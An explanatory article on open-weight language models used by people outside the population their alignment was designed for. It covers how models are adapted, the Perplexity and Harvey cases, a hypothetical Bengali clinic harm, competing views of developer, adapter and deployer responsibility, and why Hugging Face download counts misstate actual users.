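# Open-Weight Models Used by People They Were Not Aligned For

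## What an open-weight model is and whom its alignment is for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a language model that refused to answer questions on political topics sensitive in China. Within weeks, the American search company Perplexity had retrained the model to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" and put it on its own commercial platform as *R1 1776*.

R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what text a language model produces in reply to the text it receives. Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China all publish open-weight models, and companies, universities, public agencies and hobbyists build on them. Most developers also align a model before they publish it, by training it in what to say, refuse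 and favour. That training has to suit some set of users, with their languages, politics and laws, and a published model soon reaches people outside that set.

### Pretraining and alignment

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the Llama 3.1 family, released in July 2024. Training the three sizes took 39.3 million processor-hours, according to *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta's model card for the smallest. A model card is a document the developer publishes with a model, describing its uses, limits, languages and licence.

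A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Alignment turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps, which *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. In preference tuning, people (or another model) rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer can then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a separate "reward model" on those rankings to score answers, then training the language model to score highly. Or the developer can skip the reward model and train the language model on the rankings directly. A model learns to refuse in the same way as it learns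 to help, from refusals that somebody wrote as example answers or ranked above the alternatives.

Ryan and colleagues argue that developers have little control over pretraining, because the result largely reflects whatever is online. They say developers have much more control over alignment, where they choose who gives feedback, which prompts to use and who writes the example answers. This slightly understates developers' control over pretraining, because they can also choose what to filter out. DeepSeek filters the web text it collects, according to company statements in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. But alignment is where a developer most deliberately decides how a model will treat its users.

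Developers publish models from both stages. DeepSeek-V3-Base has only been pretrained, and DeepSeek trained it further to make R1. Meta offers each size of Llama 3.1 in a pretrained version for others to adapt and an instruction-tuned version for chat. Adapters who start from the pretrained version have to supply the alignment themselves, instead of inheriting Meta's from the chat version. The word "base" can be confusing because in a product name it means pretrained only, while adapters call whatever model they start from their base, aligned or not.

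### What a release hands over

People who download a model's weights run it on machines they choose, and the original developer can't see how they use it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot access what people type into a downloaded Llama model or the model's output unless they publish the text or send it to Meta. Meta therefore has no direct way to learn who Llama's users are or whether the model's refusals make sense to them.

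Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets the alignment trained into them. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's model, reports that R1's political refusals also occur outside the company's online service. The download does not include the filters a company puts around its own chatbot, and for some users this matters more. Meta warns in the Llama 3.1 model card that it did not design the model to be deployed by itself. It expects developers to add safeguards, and it supplies some as separate downloads, such as Llama Guard, which screens prompts and responses.

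Developers usually don't release the training data or code either. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) criticizes open-weight releases mainly for this, because without data or code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". Perplexity could change what R1 replied about Chinese politics, but it could not tell from the weights alone which examples had taught R1 to refuse.

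### How others alter a released model

Fine-tuning, the most common way to deliberately change a model's behaviour, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Perplexity's retraining of R1 was fine-tuning in this broad sense. To check the result, the company assembled more than 1,000 test examples on sensitive subjects in several languages, and used human annotators and other models to judge how often the answers were evasive.

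*Tenet Research Preview* (2026) describes a more recent adaptation, which was for legal work and did not target politics. Harvey, an American legal-software firm, adapted Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot. It built about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, had the model attempt them, used another model to grade the work against rubrics by legal experts, and rewarded the better attempts. The adapted model completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original K3. For each large table of K3's parameters, *W*, Harvey trained two thin tables, *B* and *A*, instead of rewriting the parameters one by one. The product of the thin tables is a correction added to the original, so the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. The job took roughly 150 processors two months, or just over 200,000 processor-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million for the largest Llama 3.1. The chips and models differ, so the comparison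 is rough, but the gap explains why a legal-software firm starts from someone else's weights.

Continued pretraining returns to the earlier stage of training and feeds the model a large body of new raw text, often to strengthen a language. People who adapt models tend to fine-tune them afterwards, and the chains of training steps get long. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes one that starts with Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. The Swallow version adds continued pretraining on a large amount of Japanese text. A further Swallow version adds fine-tuning for following instructions and for reasoning in English, and the researchers then trained that model to reason in Japanese. Four rounds of decisions, including Alibaba's, therefore shape the final model's answers.

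Quantisation stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4* is a 4-bit version of a Japanese model with 671 billion parameters. Those parameters would fill about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the 4-bit version needs about a quarter of that, plus a little for the parts kept at high precision. Nobody intends quantisation to change what a model says, but the maker still had to calibrate the compression on sample texts, and chose which languages to check by using 820 texts in Japanese and English.

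In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers generated by a larger "teacher" model, without using the teacher's weights. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a student that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash for financial work. The student can pick up the teacher's habits only through the answers the developer collects, so the developer has more control over which habits carry over than they would when fine-tuning.

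Merging combines two or more finished models into one, most simply by averaging their matching parameters. Of these operations, only merging gives a model several parents, and so several sets of intentions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the parentage of models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Their example of an ordinary family is IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct offspring are quantisations. All the later generations descend from two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes.

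### Reading off the intended population

A model's intended population is the set of users, languages and jurisdictions for which its developer designed, tested or licensed its behaviour. Its actual population is everyone who uses the model or something built on it. For Alibaba's Qwen, that includes customers of American companies. CBS News, in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), names Airbnb and Uber among the firms that use it. Few developers describe their intended population outright, so readers have to infer it.

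The clearest sign of whom a model was aligned for is the list of supported languages in its model card. For Llama 3.1, Meta lists eight: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta trained the model on more languages than these but puts their use out of scope, because Llama's output in them may not meet its thresholds for safety and helpfulness. It "strongly" discourages developers from letting the model converse in an unsupported language without fine-tuning and added controls. The licence allows anyone to fine-tune Llama for another language, such as Japanese or Swahili, but whoever does so is responsible for making sure the use is safe. Quality also varies among the supported languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 chat model scored 69 in English, 62 in Spanish and 50 in Thai.

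Another clue is whose preferences the developer collected, where the developer identifies them. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI's early alignment work drew mostly on English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. A third clue is the law that binds the developer. Chinese content rules, for instance, cover services offered to the public inside China (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*), so when DeepSeek or Alibaba tunes a model to meet them, it is tuning for the Chinese public, whoever downloads the model later. Licence terms also suggest which customers a developer expects. Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 from businesses that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months (quoted in Willison, 2026). It evidently means to serve smaller firms for free.

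These traces often conflict, sometimes within one document. In the Llama 3.1 card, Meta lists eight languages and later writes that the model "is meant to serve everyone". For Llama 4, it extended the list to twelve languages for text, but it withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. Europeans may still use finished products that contain those models. The intended population therefore includes a German speaker in Munich who uses such a product, but not one who wants to adapt the model.

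Training data can also differ from what developers intended. The developers of Tülu 2, an open chat model built on Llama 2, meant to train it on English, but Ryan and colleagues ran language detection on the training examples and found 51 languages. About 13 per cent of the material was not English.

Many developers leave no usable statement. About a third of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card. Where a card exists, it may describe only the latest model in a series of derivatives. In its model card for Rakuten AI 3.0, the Japanese internet group Rakuten (2026) lists Japanese and English as the model's languages and credits "the open-source community" without naming a base model. The maker of the quantised copy describes the architecture as DeepSeek-V3's. A shared architecture does not prove shared weights, but a deployer who reads only Rakuten's card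 would have no reason to ask whether the model had an earlier intended population.

### Kinds of mismatch

A mismatch arises when the people who use a model differ from the people it was intended for in some way relevant to its alignment. Language is the easiest difference to see. A developer who wrote and ranked example answers in English may have taught the model to decline a dangerous request in English without ever checking whether it declines the same request in Bengali.

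People who share a language can differ in values and politics, so a model can be fluent in its users' language and still not share their views. Perplexity's team objected to R1 on these grounds, writing in a post quoted by the trade site eWeek that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

The legal setting is separate from values, because people with the same values can live under different laws. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States, so a deployer may face serious legal trouble in Germany for a reply that would cause none in the United States. A developer's home law can also forbid an answer that is lawful where the user lives.

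Users may also differ from those a model was aligned for in their purpose and the level of risk it carries. Meta states that it aligned Llama 3.1's safety for "generic use cases addressing a standard set of harms" and leaves developers to tailor the rest. A bank or a hospital is not a generic use case. Albergotti reports that financial firms have hesitated over models built on Chinese releases, partly because they wonder how such a model would describe risk in the Chinese property market. A slanted answer on that subject would matter little to most users, but it could influence a lender's financial decisions.

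One deployment can involve several of these at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. Harvey trained K3 for a new purpose, legal work, but nothing in the firm's account suggests that it tried to change K3's politics.

A mismatch need not hurt anyone. The user may never ask about the subject on which the model is skewed, an adapter may have already corrected the skew, or the behaviour may suit the new users. Ryan and colleagues took chat models aimed at English speakers and tested them in nine languages. On a reading-comprehension test, alignment significantly improved scores in most of the languages and caused no significant loss in any. Stray foreign-language examples in data like Tülu's probably explain part of the improvement. On a second test, in which models had to pick an answer out of a passage, the model Zephyr, whose example answers were 99.9 per cent English, got significantly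 worse in six of the nine languages. All four of the aligned models did worse in Bengali.

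## Three views of who is responsible when alignment fits users badly

Suppose a developer in California aligns a chat model mainly in English and publishes the weights. A start-up in Dhaka fine-tunes it on Bengali health leaflets, and a clinic puts the chatbot on its website. A patient asks in Bengali how to stop taking an antidepressant. The chatbot explains how but doesn't advise seeing a doctor first, and the patient falls ill. The original model would have given that advice in English, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.

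The developer never tested the model's caution in Bengali. The start-up didn't check whether its own training had weakened that caution, and the clinic didn't test the chatbot before patients used it. One view is that the developer is responsible for the result because it chose the alignment. Another is that the start-up and the clinic are responsible because they chose the model and knew who would use it. A third is that all three are responsible, each for the part it knew about and controlled. Few writers hold one party solely responsible, but many place most of the responsibility on one side.

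### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing compensation

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, starts from the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without a given act. The developer, the hub that hosted the weights, the start-up and the clinic all meet it. Thompson also rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The developer could say that the start-up would have found another English-aligned model, and the start-up could say that the clinic would have found another supplier. If the excuse worked for one of them, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had there been no alternatives.

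According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold people responsible for a harm only if they caused it, could have known what might follow, and were free to act differently. The knowledge condition is the harder one to apply to open models. Thompson excuses ignorance only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and holds that an executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake to be responsible for it, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the developer needed to foresee only that people would use the model in languages nobody had tested, not that a clinic in Dhaka would do so.

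The start-up might argue that it had no real choice, since it may have had no affordable model aligned in Bengali to start from. Thompson's answer is that having few options does not remove responsibility. Responsibility then depends on what the start-up could realistically have done, and it could at least have tested the chatbot before selling it.

Legal responsibility often follows blame but doesn't have to. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate the victims. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay without proof that it did anything wrong. A company can also deserve blame but pay nothing because its terms of service disclaim liability. The clinic might therefore have to pay for the patient's illness even if the developer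 is most to blame.

Who was at fault last time is also a different question from who should do what next time. Someone might blame the clinic for this illness and still conclude that developers could prevent the next one more easily. Most proposals about open models concern future duties.

### The case for holding the original developer responsible

The developer knows things about the alignment that others can't easily find out, such as who wrote the example answers, in which languages, and what those answers taught the model to refuse. Perplexity had to work out R1's political habits by questioning it. Developers are also disclosing less than they used to. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) reports that most models downloaded from Hugging Face in 2022 came with some meaningful information about their training data, but by 2025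 fewer than 40 per cent did. A developer that withholds the information others need to take responsibility has little standing to say they should have known better.

The developer's choices also reach further than anyone else's. The Open Source Initiative points out that upstream decisions become downstream defaults. This matters more when adapters all start from the same few models, and the Initiative notes that about 200 models account for nearly half of Hugging Face's downloads. Kaffee and Longpre expect the dominant open models to determine "which languages are well-supported, which cultural assumptions are encoded". If a developer adds good Bengali safety examples to its training data once, everyone who later builds on the model can benefit. Otherwise, a hundred start-ups might each have to add them, and some would do it badly. This argument is about where a fix takes the least work,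 so it bears more on future duties than on blame. The Open Source Initiative does not claim that developers are to blame for whatever happens downstream.

A developer that puts a model on a public website for anyone in the world to download can also foresee that people in other countries, such as Bangladesh, will use it. Meta writes that Llama 3.1 is for everyone.

People who hold developers responsible mostly want them to test more languages and publish the results. Some developers accept at least part of this duty. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a family of multilingual open models from Switzerland, says the models' safety "should be maintained across supported languages". The developers ran the available multilingual safety tests, but admit that these do not cover every language in the training data.

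*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 of them open-weight, and found that only four reported any multilingual safety testing. Two of those four were Claude models, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so at most two of the open-weight releases reported such testing. About a third of the 23 reported no multilingual tests at all. The paper recommends that developers publish a standard "evaluation card" listing the tests they ran in each language and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores. It also found that open-weight developers disclosed more than closed ones, averaging 2.47 out of 5 against 0.75. A rule aimed only at open models would therefore apply to the developers who, on average, are already more open about their testing.

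Safety training can also make a model's answers less useful, which testing only for dangerous answers would miss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured how often a model without safety training gave a better answer than the same model with it in each language. It attributes much of the lost quality to "collateral damage from alignment recipes designed primarily around English". If this is right, developers can't excuse the loss as an unavoidable result of making models safe, because they chose the recipe, and a different one might have served Bengali speakers better without making the model more dangerous.

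The best objection is that the developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think it unlikely that an original developer could predict or deal with the risks of every later modification. The developers of *Apertus* likewise warn that others can reverse a model's safety training after release. The Californian developer's model may have been cautious in Bengali until the start-up trained it on health leaflets, in which case a test before release would have found nothing wrong.

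The reply is that a developer can still test the version it releases. It can publish the results for each language and state which languages it has not tested, without predicting later modifications. The start-up would then at least have known that nobody had checked the model's caution in Bengali.

If developers must test only the languages they officially support, however, they can comply most easily by supporting fewer. Meta does not list Bengali for Llama 3.1, so under this rule it would owe Bengali speakers only a warning. Anyone who wants to protect them has to argue that developers have a duty to foreseeable users, even those whose language is not officially supported. They must also say where that duty stops, because people will try a popular model in hundreds of languages. One natural limit is a minimum number of users in a language, but a developer can apply it only if it can find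 out who its users are.

### The case for holding adapters and deployers responsible

Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes chat models with most of their refusals trained out, states the opposite view most bluntly. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, he denies that there is any "one true correct alignment". He argues that American popular culture is only one culture and that every country has factions, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve models that suit them. His solution, which he calls "composable alignment", is for a developer to supply a model that follows instructions and for other people to add the values they want. On this account, built-in alignment is an obstacle because anyone who wants to add different values must first remove the old ones.

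Hartford also appeals to ownership, saying that a model on someone's own computer should answer its owner's questions without arguing, just as a car goes where its owner drives it. Hartford therefore tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter.

The ownership argument is strongest for someone who runs a model at home and is its adapter, deployer and user. It is weaker for the patient in Dhaka, who didn't choose the model and may not have known there was one. At most, it makes the clinic responsible. Hartford makes a similar concession, agreeing that public chat services should resist dangerous questions and calling OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes. The comparison with cars also supports both sides, since manufacturers are responsible for the brakes even though drivers are responsible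 for where they drive.

A stronger argument for making local organisations responsible is that people disagree about values. If Meta were responsible for how every Llama derivative discusses religion or elections in Bangladesh, it would have to decide what counts as a good answer. Bangladeshis could reasonably object to that even if Meta's answers were careful. Making local organisations responsible leaves the decision with people who know the dispute and are affected by the result.

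Governments and companies that want technological sovereignty make a related case for open weights. The Open Source Initiative lists privacy, security and the "ability to own and control implementation decisions" among the reasons organisations adopt open models. Open weights appeal to governments partly because a foreign supplier can't switch off or quietly alter a model that already runs on government machines. But a ministry that adopts a model to decide how it behaves can't expect the foreign developer to answer for those decisions.

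How far this argument holds depends on how much control the weights give, since developers usually withhold the training data and code. Kaffee and Longpre think countries that ignore open models risk misunderstanding "both their own dependencies and their own leverage". If the weights give a government only partial control, they can make it only partly responsible.

Adapters and deployers also know their users better. The clinic knows what its patients ask about, and could have guessed that some would ask about stopping a medicine. Williams and colleagues observe that original developers have neither the capacity nor the specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every field. Some tests are also possible only after a model has been adapted. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effect of harmless fine-tuning on safety varied with the model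 and the language of the new training data. It recommends that people who fine-tune and deploy models test them in several languages, and take particular care with small models, which changed most. The Californian developer could not have run such a test on the clinic's chatbot, because the chatbot did not exist until the start-up made it.

Finally, some researchers worry that too broad a duty would end open release. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief, recommends supporting open models while funding work to monitor their risks and build safeguards. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a commentary on the brief, notes that the brief treats liability for downstream harm as particularly problematic for open developers. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it, correct the model and cut off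 anyone who abuses it. An open developer can do none of these things once others have the weights, so the same liability would expose it to more risk, and it might decide not to publish. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) credit open models with giving developers more choice and more room to customise. Without open models, the start-up in Dhaka would lose both, and Bengali speakers would have to rely on whatever the closed services offered.

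This is a good argument against holding developers liable for whatever other people do with their models, but not for letting them keep quiet about what they tested, since publishing results they already have takes little work.

Holding only adapters and deployers responsible is also problematic because many know little about the model they start from, and a small start-up can't be expected to reconstruct a large company's alignment data. According to Williams and colleagues, an adapter may disable safeguards without realising it, and small firms facing high compliance costs may leave the market or ignore the rules.

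Downstream developers can test how a model behaves, as Perplexity did with R1. According to Williams and colleagues, adapters who have the weights may be better placed to find and fix problems than those who fine-tune a model through a company's online service. But Perplexity knew where to look, because R1's refusals about China were already well known. A start-up deploying a model in Bengali would have to guess which kinds of caution might be missing, and a deployer that doesn't know which base model it has inherited can't even guess. What downstream developers can fairly be held responsible for therefore depends on what upstream developers have told them.

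### The case for dividing responsibility

Many policy proposals divide responsibility among the actors in a model's value chain. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, states in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) that because development and deployment of open models are decentralised, responsibilities "should be distributed across multiple actors". A companion report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), lists fifteen ways to reduce harm and suggests who should take the lead on each. It draws on a workshop that the Partnership held with the software-hosting company GitHub.

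| Party | What it knows or controls | Main duties according to Srikumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The training data, the alignment and the first release | Filter the data, test for safety, publish intended uses and limits, supply safety tools |
| Adapter | What the further training was meant to change | Add safeguards for the particular use, support testing and guidance |
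| Deployer | The users, the setting and the finished product | Filter and monitor outputs, tell people that AI produced them |
| Hub | Which models it hosts and how it presents them | Moderate models, check their documentation, make guidance easy to find |

Srikumar and colleagues mostly have deliberate abuse in mind. Their main example is sexual images made without the subject's consent. Developers can make these images harder to generate, hubs can refuse to host tools for making them, and social networks can stop them from spreading. The Dhaka case fits better under what they call "reckless use", because nobody involved meant any harm. Such use comes from misguided or uninformed decisions, and better information can prevent much of it.

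Each party in the Dhaka case could have done something useful with what it already knew. The developer could have disclosed that it had tested the model's caution about medicines only in English. The start-up could have asked the model the same Bengali questions before and after fine-tuning. The clinic could have sent every question about medication to a nurse. The hub could have required the start-up to name its base model and the languages it had tested.

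Hubs may resist such a role. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that a hub could review a model's documentation before allowing downloads, but warn that this might turn the hub from a neutral platform into a publisher. It would also slow developers who release work in progress. These problems would be smaller if the hub only required a few basic facts on an upload form, rather than having to judge whether a model suits its users.

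An account of responsibility also needs to include the people who compress and repackage models. Kaffee and Longpre find that a single repackaged or quantised copy can influence which models people adopt as much as a major original release. The person who makes the copy may hardly change the model's behaviour, but can choose whether to pass on a warning about untested languages.

Public funders do not appear on the Partnership's map of the value chain, though the same reasoning applies to them. If Bangladesh's health ministry had paid for the start-up's work, it could have made Bengali safety tests a condition of the grant. A funder has this influence before the work begins, but a developer that has already published its weights does not.

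Williams and colleagues ask how governments should write such a division into law. They compare regulating adapters directly, requiring original developers to guard against risky modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law of compensation for harm. They recommend guidance for everyone and, where governments regulate original developers, some duties concerning later modifications. They would regulate adapters only if a modification raises risk to an unacceptable level and a rule would meaningfully reduce it. They also want an adapter's duties to match the size of the change it makes. For example, an adapter might only have to update the original documentation instead of writing its own, but this requires the developer to provide decent documentation.

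Their proposals need some adapting before they apply to the clinic. Williams and colleagues focus mainly on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave out deployers who use a model unmodified. Several of the duties they suggest for developers, such as vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and revoking access, depend on control that a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. Such a developer can still test the model before release, share information and set licence terms. Williams and colleagues also note that verified cases of adapted models causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that this may be because it is difficult to trace a harm back to a modification. That difficulty also makes it easy for everyone in the chain to avoid responsibility for a harm.

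### Whether a shared duty becomes nobody's duty

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied it to computing in 1996, warning that when many people contribute to a mishap, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the manufacturer had tested the machine inadequately and exaggerated its reliability, and an operator had learned to ignore its frequent, cryptic error messages. Two researchers who studied the case found it hard to blame any one person, because each failure might not have been fatal without the others.

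Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper and colleagues, extending it to pretrained models. One company builds a model for general use, another puts it to a specific use, and the mismatch between the two can cause harm. Cooper and colleagues think the first company may deserve part of the blame if it did not specify what the model was for. Blame is also harder to assign because the pretrained model is itself the work of many people. Tracing a harmful answer from the Japanese version of Qwen would mean examining all four rounds of its training.

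A duty can go unmet in such a chain even if everyone behaves reasonably. The developer expects whoever adapts the model to tailor it to their users. The start-up assumes a famous company has already made it safe, and the clinic assumes the start-up has checked, so nobody tests the chatbot in Bengali. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge this risk of "responsibility falling through the cracks", and Thompson writes, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it".

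Thompson proposes making particular people responsible, in advance, for monitoring an organisation and fixing its flaws. These overseers must be independent enough to criticise the organisation and know it well enough to see what is wrong, which can be hard to combine. Thompson admits that this adds to the number of people involved, but it gives them precise duties. If one named employee of the start-up had to approve the Bengali safety tests, the missing test would be that person's failure, however many other causes the patient's illness had.

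This suggests that a shared duty is real only if an outsider can say, after something goes wrong, who failed to do what. "The developer publishes safety results for each language it lists, and the adapter repeats the tests after fine-tuning" meets that standard, but "Everyone must ensure that the model suits its users" does not. The Partnership's scheme meets it only partly, because Srikumar and colleagues mark several possible duties as needing more exploration and still list as an open question which parties are best suited to which tasks.

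Thompson was writing about organisations, where somebody has the authority to appoint overseers. Nobody has that authority over a developer in California, a start-up in Dhaka and an anonymous person who uploaded a compressed copy. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability requires a "forum" of people or institutions that can demand an explanation and perhaps impose a penalty. Precise duties help much less if the people they protect can't enforce them. The patient can complain to the clinic, and perhaps to a Bangladeshi regulator, but neither may be able to make the developer reply.

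Cooper and colleagues argue for strict liability, which would make whoever is best positioned to prevent a harm pay for it, even without proof of fault, so that victims no longer bear the cost of "bad luck". The patient could then get compensation without proving which step in the chain went wrong. It's less clear who is best positioned. The clinic and the start-up could have tested the finished chatbot, but the developer could more easily correct a weakness that affects every derivative. Making the developer strictly liable would also again threaten open release.

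Compensation does little for people whose injury is hard to identify. A chatbot might give Bengali speakers evasive answers about their own history, or refuse them help that it gives English speakers, without harming any one of them enough to justify a lawsuit. Cooper and colleagues raise a related difficulty. When a system makes more errors for one group than another, it isn't obvious whether the company owes an explanation to the whole group, which faced a higher risk, or only to the members whom an error harmed.

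The problem of many hands is therefore a strong objection to sharing responsibility vaguely, but a weaker one to dividing it into specific tasks. Making one party responsible for everything would let the patient know whom to hold responsible, but it would require that party to do things it can't. The developer can't test changes the start-up hasn't made yet, and the start-up can't inspect alignment data the developer keeps secret.

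### Questions that divide the three views

Much of this disagreement depends on facts, but some of it is about values, such as how much protection people would give up for the freedom to adapt models.

- Can developers know who their users are? If they can see that many people use a model in Bengali, they can't plead ignorance about Bengali speakers. If they can't, it is fairer to limit their duty to the languages they claim to support.
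- Does alignment travel with the weights? If refusals and slants survive fine-tuning, the original developer's choices still help to cause what users see years later. If adapters routinely overwrite them, more of the responsibility moves downstream.
- Whom does the alignment fit badly? Developers could have found and fixed a lack of caution in a widely spoken language. They have less claim to settle disputes over religion or national politics, where local organisations are better placed to choose.
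- Can local work repair the fit? A start-up can fairly be blamed for failing to make a cheap and reliable repair, but not for failing to make one that only a large laboratory could afford. The answer may differ between removing a political refusal and restoring caution in Bengali.
- Do adapters disclose what they inherited? A deployer that knows its model's base can look up the base's known faults and test for them. If adapters leave that information out, the deployer can't do its share, and dividing responsibility works much less well in practice than it does on paper.

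## What download counts show about the actual users

Developers can't see who runs the weights they publish, so the nearest thing to a public record of users is the download count that Hugging Face displays for each model. Several research groups have used these counts to measure how far open models have spread. The counts are reasonable evidence of whose models are popular but poor evidence of who uses them, because one download may lead to no users or to millions, and the public count doesn't include the downloader's location.

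### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face counts a model's downloads by counting requests for a "query file" in the model's folder, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A large model comes as many files, so counting every file would turn one download into dozens. By default the query file is usually config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure, though some software libraries have their own rule. Someone who opens config.json but never downloads the weights still adds one to the count.

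Software that already has a model can still add to its download count. Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details about it. Programs often send a HEAD request to check whether a stored copy is current, so a server that restarts ten times a day may add ten downloads to the count without receiving any new weights.

Download counts can overstate the number of people using models in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on home computers. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately because each one usually contains a whole model. Someone who downloads a folder with eight compressed versions therefore adds eight to the count, though Hugging Face expects most people to take only one.

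Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* states that all the files one IP address requests within five minutes count as a single dataset download. Model counts have no such rule, and *Publisher Analytics* describes the ordinary figures as "not deduplicated by user".

Even all-time download totals can fall. In June 2026 a forum user asked, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, why the totals for several models had dropped from one day to the next. A running total can fall only if someone removes downloads already counted, and the user wondered whether Hugging Face had started removing duplicates or bots.

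### Errors in both directions

Automated downloads inflate the counts most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its developers test it automatically whenever they change the code, and the tests download OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

Old models account for many of these downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest's summary of Hugging Face's summer report, notes that 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers so that search software can compare them, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. Much of its traffic may come from working search systems, but it can't have anywhere near 1.55 billion users.

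AI agents have begun to add their own traffic. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven of the site's new repositories (project folders) in September 2026. An agent may download a model for a real person, but it can download the same model many times for one task.

Other errors make the counts too low. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a large deployment can count as one download if the company keeps its own copy and doesn't download the model again. Cloud providers also store copies for their customers. People who get a model from another hub, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, don't appear in Hugging Face's figures.

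These errors can badly mislead a developer. Suppose a software firm in Oregon tests its product on a model 200 times a day for 30 days, 500 hobbyists in Germany download the model once each, and a phone company in Bangladesh downloads it once and puts it in an app for two million customers.

| Downloader (all figures invented) | Raw downloads in a month | Downloads, at most one per user per day | People using the model |
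|---|---|---|---|
| Test server in Oregon | 6,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Hobbyists in Germany | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Phone company in Bangladesh | 1 | 1 | 2,000,000 |

In the raw count, 92 per cent of downloads come from Oregon, where the model is tested but not used. Counting each downloader at most once a day removes nearly all of the test traffic, and Germany then accounts for 94 per cent. Bangladesh has 0.2 per cent of the filtered downloads but almost all of the users. No filter can correct this, because Hugging Face has no record of the phone company's customers. A developer that had aligned the model in English and German would see no reason from these counts to test it in Bengali.

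### Whose models have spread

*The ATOM Report* is the most detailed account of downloads of text-generating language models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent models that take in text and produce text, excluding image generators and embedding models (such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2), which are among the most downloaded files on the site. This makes their figures more useful than site-wide totals for questions about alignment, since an embedding model produces no answers, refusals or opinions.

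Models are counted as Chinese, American or European by the headquarters of the organisation that released them. Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, up from 97 million a year earlier. American models had 723 million, up from 177 million, and European models had 163 million. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen, which had 942 million downloads by March 2026.

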